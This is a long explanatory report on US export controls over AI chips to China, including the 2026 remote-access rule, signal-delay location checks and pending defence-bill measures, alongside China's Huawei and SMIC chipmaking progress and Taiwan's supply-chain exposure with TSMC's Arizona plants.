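Huang's denials are mostly about what he and Nvidia believed, but a seller that ignores warning signs can still break export law. Investigators will want to know what Nvidia's staff had seen before June 2025, so they will look at that as well as where the chips went. Huang said Nvidia was still looking into Megaspeed and would cooperate with the government. He was due to testify to the House Intelligence Committee in private on December 10.

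### The argument over renting

Even without smuggling, Chinese companies could have rented chips they were not allowed to buy, because BIS had long held that its rules did not cover cloud computing. In guidance of May 31, 2026, BIS still let bona fide data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules continue existing operations.

There is a reasonable case for allowing rentals, though it is stronger for inference than for training. The owner can cut off a customer, but nobody can take back an H200 that has reached Shanghai. The rent also pays for data centres that belong to American or friendly companies, and Chinese developers keep writing software for Nvidia's chips. The power to cut off a customer matters more for inference, which the customer needs every day. A customer with 20,000 H200s could train the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example in about ten weeks and copy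 the weights home, and cutting it off after that would not remove the model.

### What counts as significant computing

The Commerce Department had been working on a remote-access rule before Huang resigned, and BIS released it four days after he left. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen before.

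Since November 19, an exporter has needed a licence to send AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau. The threshold is 12 million TPP, added up over the chips those customers can use:

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H200s

12,000,000 / 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

Running at half their peak speed, 758 H200s would take about five years to train the trillion-parameter model. The threshold therefore lets a Chinese carmaker or university rent a modest number of chips but rules out training a leading model at one site.

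BIS also adds together "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data so that they operate as one. Without this provision, an operator could split a large cluster between two buildings. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H200s from each of five unconnected operators. Slow links between the sites would make it hard to train one large model on all 3,500 chips, but would matter little for inference, because each site can answer its own users.

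| Planned use of the chips | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A German operator rents 700 H200s in Frankfurt to a Chinese company | No, at 11.1 million TPP |
| The same operator rents out 800 | Yes, at 12.7 million |
| It rents out 400 at each of two linked sites | Yes, for the same total |
| A Malaysian operator buys 100 H200s for Malaysian customers | Yes, because of the country |
| An American company equips its own site in Malaysia for American customers | No, if it qualifies, but the exporter must report the sale |
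| A company in Texas buys chips from an American seller and rents them to a Chinese company | No, because nothing is exported |

The case in Texas shows a large gap in the rule. After the rule came out, Nanos and colleagues pointed out that Chinese companies could still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that this is because BIS narrowed its old position on cloud computing without abandoning it. The rule controls shipments of chips, so it has little effect on chips that never leave the United States.

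The rule also covers later changes of plan. If the German operator buys chips for local customers and then wants to rent 800 to a Chinese company, it may need a licence at that point, even though the chips are already in Frankfurt. Putting the American chips inside a foreign server does not avoid the requirement, because the operator cannot rely on the de minimis test. An exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which video or product to show someone next, could matter a good deal to ByteDance.

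### Countries, deadlines and foundries

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need licences for AI chips because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick judged that they carried a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, Johnson reports. The rule also restored the older country requirements, ending doubts about how much of the unenforced Diffusion Rule still applied.

Data centres that were already providing significant computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they may "face future export restrictions". This threat should work on an operator that plans to keep buying Nvidia chips every year, but it matters much less to one that has all the chips it wants.

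BIS narrowed the ways foundries and packaging companies can overcome the January 2025 presumption about advanced logic chips. The change affects some chips from designers that BIS has neither approved nor authorised, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

BIS also formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including several licence exceptions and the control on model weights. Developers no longer need a licence under that control to send unpublished weights abroad. BIS kept the exception for companies that need chips to develop or make hardware. It also kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, which it needs in order to license a shipment from Taiwan to Brazil.

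### Objections and enforcement

BIS issued the rule without asking for comments first and is accepting them until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster expects objections to the threshold and to the method of adding up linked sites. It also calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals "contestable". Operators have a fair complaint about those claims, because many signed Chinese tenants when BIS's published opinions allowed it.

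The rule affected business within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had put loans for some projects on hold. Much of the cost therefore falls on companies in countries that the United States wants as customers. China had threatened to retaliate but did not reinstate its gallium ban.

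BIS has few people to check compliance. In 2025 it had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, according to the Center for a New American Security. An officer who visits a data centre can count servers, but to enforce the new rule would also need to know who rents them, who owns each tenant and whether the site shares work with another one. BIS has therefore put much of the burden on exporters, foundries and data centres, which must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. A careful company will do this, but a false end user will still give it false answers.

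The rule may also encourage smuggling. A Chinese company that has lost access to rented Blackwell chips cannot buy them legally, so it has more reason to pay smugglers for them. Enforcement against rentals and smuggling needs to improve together.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

Officials could check more chips if the chips reported where they were. One method uses the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply after one millisecond gives:

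maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × 0.001 s / 2 = 100 km

The calculation divides by two because the signal has to go both ways. Real cables take detours and equipment adds delay, so the chip is usually much closer than the maximum. An operator can delay the reply to make a chip seem further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. Over a radio link, which is faster than fibre, the limit would be 150 kilometres.

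This is accurate enough for many export checks, which only need to establish the country. Singapore is about 2,000 kilometres from the nearest part of mainland China. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away, even if the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum, so it cannot be on the mainland. Checking a chip in northern Thailand, close to the Chinese border, would require a trusted server much nearer to it.

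The method fails if someone extracts the key from a chip, because another computer in Singapore could then respond in its place. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip. The lack of a response doesn't show where the chip is, but inspectors can use it to decide which customers to visit first, which would help an agency with so few inspectors. Location checks would not address renting, since a rented chip is where its owner says it is.

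Nvidia has developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help locate its chips. On November 30, Nvidia announced that customers outside the United States whose business is renting out AI chips would have to adopt it (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The requirement should help with customers that keep buying from Nvidia, but it will not reach chips that smugglers have already taken.

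### Three measures in the defence bill

On December 8, 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which included three measures on chips. Supporters of contested measures often try to attach them to this bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. The House could vote within days, but none of the three measures was law yet.

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would leave the H200 open to licensing, but Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Congress would probably have to pass a new law to block a licence, and the president could veto that law. Shepardson and Freifeld report that the defence bill would also require the Commerce Department to license remote access. That requirement could close the gap for data centres in the United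 States, depending on how the department wrote it.

The Chip Security Act would direct the department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Inventory monitoring could be as simple as a regular count of serial numbers, so the act might not lead to signal-delay tests.

The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines, including those made by ASML and Tokyo Electron. Allied governments would have 150 days to match American controls. Chris McGuire, a White House official under Biden, said that negotiators had softened the act, but that it would still ban the use of US technology in several advanced tools that China can now buy. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, which an earlier version of the act would have banned outright. The act would largely reverse the approach of December 2024, when BIS left control of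 exports by the biggest Japanese and Dutch toolmakers to their own governments.

In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to remove a similar chip measure from the defence bill. This time the Megaspeed affair helped build support for the measures. Faisal reports that Senator Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's chairman, gave the last approval they needed shortly before Huang's hearing. Tiahrt (2026) still argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that the measures should be left out to avoid harming the American AI chip industry.

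In July, Beijing called the three measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The MATCH Act gives China the most reason to retaliate, because China cannot yet replace the chipmaking machines the act would restrict, whereas it has been turning away Nvidia chips itself. The act is also the hardest on US allies. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, and the Dutch government would have to restrict those sales itself or let Washington do it.

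## China's own AI chips and chipmaking tools, 2020–2026

Huawei launched its first Ascend AI chip in 2018 and the larger Ascend 910 in 2019, according to *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a speech by one of the company's rotating chairmen. TSMC made Huawei's best chips until US rules cut Huawei off in 2020. Since then, Huawei has depended on SMIC, except for dies that TSMC made for a front company. SMIC has never been able to buy an EUV machine.

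### Seven nanometres without EUV

Engineers describe how tightly a process packs its lines by the pitch, the distance from the centre of one line to the centre of the next. By the Rayleigh criterion, the smallest pitch the best DUV machines can print in one exposure is:

2 × 0.25 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 71 nanometres

In practice the limit is closer to 80. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took apart a Huawei phone chip made on N+3, SMIC's newest process. They found transistor fins only about 32 nanometres apart. Their measurements fit this sequence:

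1. A DUV machine prints lines 128 nanometres apart.
2. Other machines coat the lines with a thin film, then etch it away everywhere except on the sides of each line.
3. They remove the original lines. Two thin walls remain for each one, 64 nanometres apart.
4. They repeat the process with the walls as the new lines, which leaves four walls for each original line, 32 nanometres apart.

A circuit needs more than parallel lines, so the plant has to expose the layer again through other masks to cut the lines into pieces. The heise online article *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* reports that SMIC and Huawei apparently now expose some layers up to four times.

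The extra steps add cost and more chances of misalignment. If 30 of them each ruined 0.5% of the dies, 14% would be lost before counting any other defect. Bits&Chips' *China lines up multi-patterning to bypass EUV* notes that Intel had trouble with the same technique on its 10-nanometre process.

SMIC also makes chips more slowly than TSMC. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to packaged chip, compared with three for similar processes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. SMIC's engineers therefore wait longer to find out whether a change has worked.

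N+3 fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's 6-nanometre process, which, unlike N+3, uses EUV. But that TSMC process is several generations old, and Nvidia's Rubin chips use a newer process that fits about 224 million. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC's next process could reach about 138 million, but it would require more steps and leave less room for error.

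Poor yields affect large AI chips most. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, calculates that a defect density that gives a 137-square-millimetre phone chip a 70% yield would give an 800-square-millimetre die a 12% yield. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded in March that N+3 would not be viable for large AI chips.

Huawei went ahead with smaller dies. Its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, joins two dies of about 665 square millimetres. The Ascend 950, made on N+3, joins two of about 400. At the phone chip's defect density, the difference is large:

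| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of each die, square millimetres | 665 | 400 |
| Dies per 300-millimetre wafer | About 80 | About 143 |
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Two-die chips per wafer | 7 | 25 |

### The Ascend 950 and its rivals

Smaller dies make Huawei's 950 somewhat slower than its 910C. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, the 910C performs up to 800 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a TPP of 12,800. The 950 performs 1,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers, for a TPP of 8,000. But the 950 supports 8-bit and 4-bit formats, which AI developers increasingly use and the 910C doesn't support.

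Huawei sells the 950 in two versions with the same processor. The 950PR came out in early 2026 and has slower, cheaper memory. Huawei designed it for processing a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but depends less on fast memory. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, has faster memory for training and for generating the answer.

Demand for Huawei's 950DT chip exceeds supply. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, plans to install at least 160,000 of them at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). That is half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei has raised the chip's price by 60%, citing tight component supplies.

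On November 30, 2026, Huawei's cloud business also began renting out Ascend 950 clusters to customers abroad, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). It probably has little to offer them yet, because so many orders at home are unfilled. Huawei has also moved up the first version of its next-generation Ascend 960 from the end of 2027 to the first quarter of that year, TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reported.

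Cambricon, Huawei's best-known Chinese rival, aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. ByteDance is an important customer. Alibaba, Baidu and Biren design AI chips too. Most of these companies compete with Huawei for scarce memory, and Cambricon also needs SMIC's wafers, so more supply for one company can leave less for the others.

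### Compared with Nvidia

The closest Nvidia equivalent to the 950DT is the B300, the fastest of the Blackwell chips. The prices below are Epoch AI's rough assumptions.

| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit speed, trillions of operations a second | 2,000 | 13,500 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 144 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes a second | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Price | $20,000 | $40,000 |

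The B300 has nearly seven times the peak arithmetic speed of the 950DT but only twice the memory bandwidth. At these prices, a Huawei customer pays 3.4 times as much for the same peak arithmetic speed and no more for the same bandwidth. The 950DT is therefore much more competitive for answering users' queries than for training. Even the H200, which the US government now licenses for export to China, has almost twice the 950DT's TPP.

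Huawei tries to make up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its largest system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, can hold 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack holds 72.

| | Atlas 950 SuperPoD, full size | Nvidia rack with B300s |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 8,192 | 72 |
| 4-bit speed, 10¹⁸ operations a second | 16 | 0.97 |
| High-speed memory, terabytes | 1,152 | About 21 |
| Cabinets | 160 | 1 |

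About 17 Nvidia racks would match the SuperPoD's computing speed. Huawei has exhibited smaller versions. According to *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), the one it prepared for a conference in October had 1,024 chips. Its stated speed of 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second is about that of two Nvidia racks.

Each chip in an Nvidia rack can send 900 gigabytes a second to the other chips in the rack, even when they all transmit at once, but only about 100 to chips in other racks. A Huawei chip can send about 1,000 gigabytes a second into its network, but data for a distant chip passes through several layers of shared links, which can get congested.

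The SuperPoD should do best on models made up of many small "expert" networks, only a few of which handle each token. Engineers can spread the experts over hundreds of chips, which exchange many short messages. Epoch AI thinks this could narrow the gap with Nvidia, but finds too little evidence from real workloads to say by how much.

Power use is harder to compare, and the best public evidence comes from phones. Ahmad and Wagner found that the fastest processor core in Huawei's chip draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more work on one watt. The gap comes partly from Apple's designs and partly from TSMC's newer process. Large chip networks also use a lot of electricity. Huawei says that new optical parts will save more than 550 kilowatts in a 4,096-chip Ascend 960 system, or about 134 watts per chip. China's ample electricity makes high power use less of a handicap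 than it would be in most countries.

Software is a bigger problem for training. CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, is years behind. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. The Straits Times reported in September 2026 that leading Chinese developers still trained their models largely on Nvidia chips but relied more on Chinese chips to run them. Huawei has been publishing CANN's code so that outsiders can fix it, and the 950 supports a style of programming closer to Nvidia's.

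### How many chips Huawei can make

Two limits determine Huawei's output:

logic limit = wafers × dies per wafer × yield / dies per chip

memory limit = HBM stacks / stacks per chip

Output cannot exceed the lower of the two. Take the Ascend 910C, and suppose that SMIC gives it 10,000 wafers a month at a yield of 30%:

120,000 wafers a year × 80 × 0.3 / 2 ≈ 1.4 million chips

SMIC could spare the wafers. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, put its advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. But each 910C needs eight stacks of HBM, and they expected CXMT, China's main memory maker, to produce only about two million stacks that year:

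2 million / 8 = 250,000 chips

Memory is by far the tighter limit. Doubling the yield to 60% would give Huawei another 1.4 million pairs of dies, but it couldn't turn them into finished chips without more memory. This is why Patel and colleagues expected output to fall in 2026 unless China got more foreign HBM. They estimated that Huawei could have made over five million 910Cs if memory had been plentiful.

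Huawei found a partial way around the limit by putting slower memory in the 950PR. Epoch AI estimates its 2026 production by matching each chip with a source of memory:

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, from stockpiles and smuggling |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

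Only 240,000 of the total 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM. The smuggling figures are speculative, as Epoch AI acknowledges, because they rest on unexplained jumps in distributors' revenue.

### Why the estimates differ

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascend chips that year, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Patel and colleagues estimated 805,000, including chips built with some of the more than 2.9 million dies Huawei had obtained from TSMC. An estimate of SMIC's production alone would be much lower, but they thought 200,000 was too low even for that, since SMIC could make over a million dies with a small share of its capacity.

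Figures also differ because people count different things. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reports that Huawei planned for up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, including dies in stock. If every chip uses two dies, that is at most 800,000 chips.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* deliberately assumes a high number of Huawei chips in 2026, two million, to show that Huawei would still fall far short of Nvidia.

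Estimates of China's AI chip output look even smaller when measured in computing power. In Senate testimony, Feith (2026) cited an IFP estimate that Huawei's 2026 output would equal only 62,000–160,000 Nvidia B300s.

| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler | 200,000 chips | – |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 chips | Under 1 million chips without more foreign HBM |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 chips | 1.5 million chips |
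| Huawei's reported plan | – | Up to 1.6 million dies |
| Council on Foreign Relations, deliberately high | 800,000 chips | 2 million chips |
| IFP | – | Equivalent of 62,000–160,000 B300s |

IFP's estimate is closer to Epoch AI's than it looks. Epoch AI's estimate includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s, which equal about 160,000 B300s when measured by 4-bit speed. That is already the top of IFP's range before the older 910Cs are added. Epoch AI puts Huawei's whole output at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s, based on 8-bit speed, or 16-bit speed for the 910C.

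For 2025, the independent estimates are more convincing than Kessler's because they explain where the dies and memory came from. The 2026 estimates are less certain because they depend on how much foreign HBM Huawei had left and how well CXMT's production went, and neither company publishes those numbers. All of these estimates leave out Cambricon and other rivals. If Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's production of AI computing power, as Epoch AI assumes, the national total would be about a quarter higher than Huawei's.

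### Memory, machines and EUV

Chinese companies obtained about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before US controls took full effect. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including seven million in the month between BIS's December 2024 announcement and the compliance deadline, according to Patel and colleagues. A 910C uses eight stacks, so the 13 million were enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

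CXMT is making HBM for sale, but in small quantities. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT used 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and will use 30,000 a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Its technology is about two generations behind the leaders'. CXMT bought years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected to be put on the Entity List, but BIS had not listed it by September 2025.

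Huawei has spent more than $9 billion on chipmaking tools, both to equip its own plants and to copy the tools. SiCarrier, a toolmaker that works closely with Huawei and is backed by the city of Shenzhen, has raised $2.8 billion. It has published a patterning method for making 5-nanometre chips with DUV machines, as chentfred explains in *SiCarrier's SAQP-Class Patterning Technique*. Getting a plant to use the method at a good yield would take much more work.

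Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine that could generate EUV light but had not yet made working chips. ASML took years to get from its first standard EUV machines to mass production. Epoch AI thinks Chinese companies are unlikely to produce advanced lithography machines before 2030.

Huawei's main alternative is LogicFolding, its name for stacking one layer of logic on another. Huawei started with phone chips in 2026 and plans to use the technique in Ascend chips from 2030. Stacking fits more transistors in the same area without shrinking them, but both layers have to work. At a 70% yield per layer, 49% of the pairs would be good. At 12%, the figure for a very large die, fewer than 2% would be.

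China is strong in chip packaging, and most of the machines that bond the layers need no export licence. But Nvidia is also expected to use stacked logic in 2028, on a much denser process.

### Did the controls speed up self-supply?

How far China has moved toward self-supply in chips depends on whether self-supply is measured by Chinese chips' share of sales in China, by how many chips China makes, or by how much its chip plants rely on Chinese machines.

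The controls have almost certainly raised the Chinese share of AI chip sales in China. Some analysts expect it to reach 90%, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. But the share can rise without any increase in Chinese production. If buyers get a million Chinese chips and a million foreign ones, the Chinese share is 50%. If they then get 900,000 fewer foreign chips, the Chinese share rises to 91%, but the total falls from 2 million chips to 1.1 million.

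China's total output of AI chips is probably lower than it would have been without the controls. Before the United States intervened, Huawei had a working AI chip and access to TSMC, the best foundry in the world. It then lost TSMC, and later its supply of HBM. The estimate that Huawei could have made five million 910Cs in 2026 with enough memory suggests how much the HBM controls alone may have reduced its output. That is an upper figure, because it assumes that SMIC would have given all its advanced capacity to Ascend chips and that customers would have bought them. Without any controls, many would have bought from Nvidia instead.

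The claim is strongest for machines and manufacturing skill. Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022, but by 2024 it was the world's fourth-largest buyer, spending $7.3 billion. A state fund set up in May 2024 invested $2 billion in CXMT. The government has also directed SMIC to license its two newest processes to Hua Hong, another foundry. This spreads SMIC's knowledge to plants that a control aimed at SMIC would not cover. Chinese AI developers who cannot get enough Nvidia chips have good reason to help Huawei fix its software.

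A comparison with other Chinese phone makers supports the same conclusion. Xiaomi and Oppo can still use TSMC for their phone chips, and they do. Huawei cannot, so it paid for the slower and more expensive development of SMIC's processes. The comparison is imperfect because Huawei was already a much more ambitious chip designer and has closer ties to the state.

Some of this progress would have happened without the export controls. Beijing had been calling for self-sufficiency since 2006 and made chips a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015. Chinese output of all kinds of chips rose from 109 billion in 2015 to 484 billion in 2025, according to *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade* (Wang, 2026). This expansion began well before the 2022 controls, but the total counts a one-cent chip the same as an Ascend AI chip, so it is a poor measure of China's progress in AI.

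Beijing's import limits also created some of Huawei's guaranteed demand. In 2026 Washington licensed H200s, but Beijing kept most of them out, admitting them case by case, as James reported. Beijing might have protected Huawei from Nvidia even without American controls, or the controls might have persuaded it that relying on Nvidia was too dangerous. The import limits fit both explanations.

To settle the matter, researchers would need to estimate what Chinese companies would have achieved if Nvidia had sold its chips freely in China, TSMC had taken Huawei's orders and ASML had sold EUV machines to Chinese chipmakers. They would have to work out how much Beijing would still have spent, how many customers Huawei would have kept, and how much Huawei's engineers would have learned from working with TSMC.

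A more practical test would compare Chinese toolmakers' sales of restricted and unrestricted kinds of chipmaking machine. If both grew at the same rate before 2022 but sales of the restricted kinds grew faster afterwards, the controls would be a likely cause of the faster growth. If Congress passes the MATCH Act, which would restrict more kinds of machine, researchers could repeat the comparison for those.

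The machines that bond stacked chips are mostly free of export controls, and Chinese customers have been buying more of them abroad. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Even so, the Chinese toolmaker Naura developed its own bonding machine, which it unveiled in March 2026.

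## Taiwan's exposure and the effort to move production, 2020–2026

Washington can deny China the best AI chips largely because TSMC makes them. But American AI companies also depend on TSMC, and most of its plants are on Taiwan's west coast, within reach of the Chinese military. The strait between Taiwan and China is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. Beijing claims Taiwan and has never ruled out taking it by force. In 2019 Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometres, according to a 2021 study by the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group.

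### What an earthquake, a blockade or a war would stop

Earthquakes have so far disrupted TSMC's production for days rather than months. After a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in April 2024, the company had more than 70% of its machines running again within ten hours, and it estimated the loss at about $92 million. A weaker earthquake nearer its Tainan plants in January 2025 cost more. An earthquake centered on Hsinchu or Tainan could be much worse, but engineers and suppliers could still reach the plants to make repairs.

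A blockade would probably stop Taiwan's chip plants by cutting off their fuel. Finished chips are light enough to fly out, but Taiwan imports more than 95% of its energy, nearly all of it by sea, and closed its last nuclear reactor in May 2025. CSIS ran 26 war games of a Chinese blockade that year and found that, without new deliveries, natural gas, which supplies nearly half of Taiwan's electricity, would last about ten days, coal seven weeks and oil 20 weeks. The government could ration power and put chip plants first, but TSMC alone uses roughly a tenth of the supply, and hospitals, water pumps and the armed forces would need it too. Power was already tight in peacetime, and techsoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* calls Taiwan's energy stability a "high-wire act" as new plants add to demand.

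A war could destroy the plants or scatter the people who run them. The 2021 study estimated that replacing Taiwan's foundries elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion. Samsung and Intel could not take over the orders right away, because a designer has to rework a chip for another company's process, which often takes more than a year.

Stockpiles would not cover such a gap. The Commerce Department found that the median buyer's stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021. Many companies have since built larger reserves, but AI chips have been too scarce to stockpile in bulk. TSMC held 87 days of inventory in mid-2026, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), but much of that is unfinished wafers inside the plants. Existing data centres would keep AI services running, but the supply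 of new computing power would shrink to what other countries could make.

Published estimates of the damage differ mainly because they count different things:

- The 2021 study assumed only that Taiwan's foundries stopped for a year. It put the loss at about $490 billion of electronics makers' revenue.
- Rhodium Group, a research company in New York, assumed in 2022 that a blockade halted Taiwan's trade. It found well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, before any sanctions or military response.
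- Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a year-long blockade would cut world output by 5% in the first year. A war that drew in the United States would cut it by about 10%, or $10 trillion. This includes lost trade, disrupted shipping and falling markets as well as missing chips.

The chip losses in all three depend on how far manufacturers can adapt. A carmaker that lacks one chip may be unable to finish the car, as carmakers cut off from Nexperia found in 2025, or it may find a substitute within months. No halt on this scale has happened before, so the figures are more useful as order-of-magnitude estimates than as forecasts.

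### The shortage of 2020–2021 and the CHIPS Act

Carmakers cancelled chip orders when the pandemic began in 2020, and foundries gave the capacity to makers of computers and phones. When car sales recovered, carmakers had to wait for chips. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that they lost production of 7.7 million vehicles in 2021. The shortage occurred without an attack or blockade, and most of the missing chips were cheap and made with old processes.

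The shortage helped persuade Congress to pass the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022. The law set aside $39 billion in subsidies for making chips in the United States. The U.S. share of world wafer production fell from 37% in 1990 to less than 10% in 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*. The law also gave companies a tax credit worth 25% of their spending on plants and equipment, and Congress raised the credit to 35% in 2025. Companies that took subsidies had to limit their expansion in China for ten years.

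Most of the money went to leading-edge plants, which would have done little for carmakers in 2021 but do address the danger of losing Taiwan's chip production. TSMC won $6.6 billion in grants for three plants in Arizona. The Commerce Department paid out awards as companies reached construction and production milestones, so construction delays also delayed funding.

### What TSMC makes in Arizona

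TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020, planning to spend $12 billion and make 20,000 wafers a month from 2024. It then struggled to find enough skilled workers to install the equipment. Fortune (2024) reported that TSMC had delayed full production at the first plant until 2025 and the second plant's start, originally planned for 2026, until 2027 or 2028, though early yields at the first plant were higher than in Taiwan.

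Only the first Arizona plant is producing chips. It has made them in volume on N4, a 4-nanometre-class process, since late 2024. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) cites Apple's figure of more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026. If the average chip measures 100 square millimetres, a wafer yields roughly 600 good ones, so 100 million chips would need about 170,000 wafers. That is about 1% of the around 17 million wafers TSMC can make each year across all its processes. The plant also makes wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but neither company publishes how many.

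The newest processes reach Arizona years after Taiwan:

| Process | Volume production in Taiwan | Volume production in Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| N4 | 2022 | Late 2024 |
| N3 | End of 2022 | Planned for the third quarter of 2027 |
| N2 | Late 2025 | Planned by the end of the decade |
| A14, the generation after N2 | Planned for 2028 | No date |

The N3 date is earlier than originally scheduled, according to *台积电法说会* (张). The building was finished in 2025, and TSMC is now installing machines there. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the third plant should begin receiving its machines in September 2027.

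TSMC has raised its planned spending in Arizona to $265 billion, including $100 billion added in July 2026. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that month that the opening dates of the new plants would depend on the market. When TSMC broke ground on a fifth plant on December 4, Trump put the total at $365 billion, and the company corrected the figure.

Making chips outside Taiwan costs more. TSMC expects its overseas plants to reduce its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and three to four later. Four points of its $40.2 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2026 would be $1.6 billion, which the company can afford with a gross margin of 67.7%. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in 2025 that chips from Arizona cost between 5% and 20% more than those from Taiwan. The added cost is small compared with the price of a finished AI server.

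Even so, Taiwan will remain the centre of advanced chipmaking. TSMC plans to build 13 more leading-edge and packaging plants there over the next several years and five or six elsewhere (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). It intends to make about 30% of its 2-nanometre and newer chips in the United States (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*).

### The return trip for packaging

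A Blackwell chip made in Arizona still depends on Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* traced the route in July 2026:

1. TSMC makes the wafers near Phoenix.
2. It flies them about 7,000 miles to Taiwan, where it has all its CoWoS packaging capacity.
3. Workers there cut up the wafers and mount two processor dies with eight stacks of HBM. None of the memory comes from the United States.
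4. Contract manufacturers build the packaged chips into servers, some of them in Texas.

A blockade would break this chain at the second step, leaving Arizona with wafers it could not turn into AI chips. Amkor and others package advanced chips outside Taiwan, but they would need time to qualify Nvidia's products and could not match TSMC's volume. Taiwan's packaging industry is hard to copy because its companies work closely together, and Domino Theory cites cultural differences as an obstacle in addition to the technical ones.

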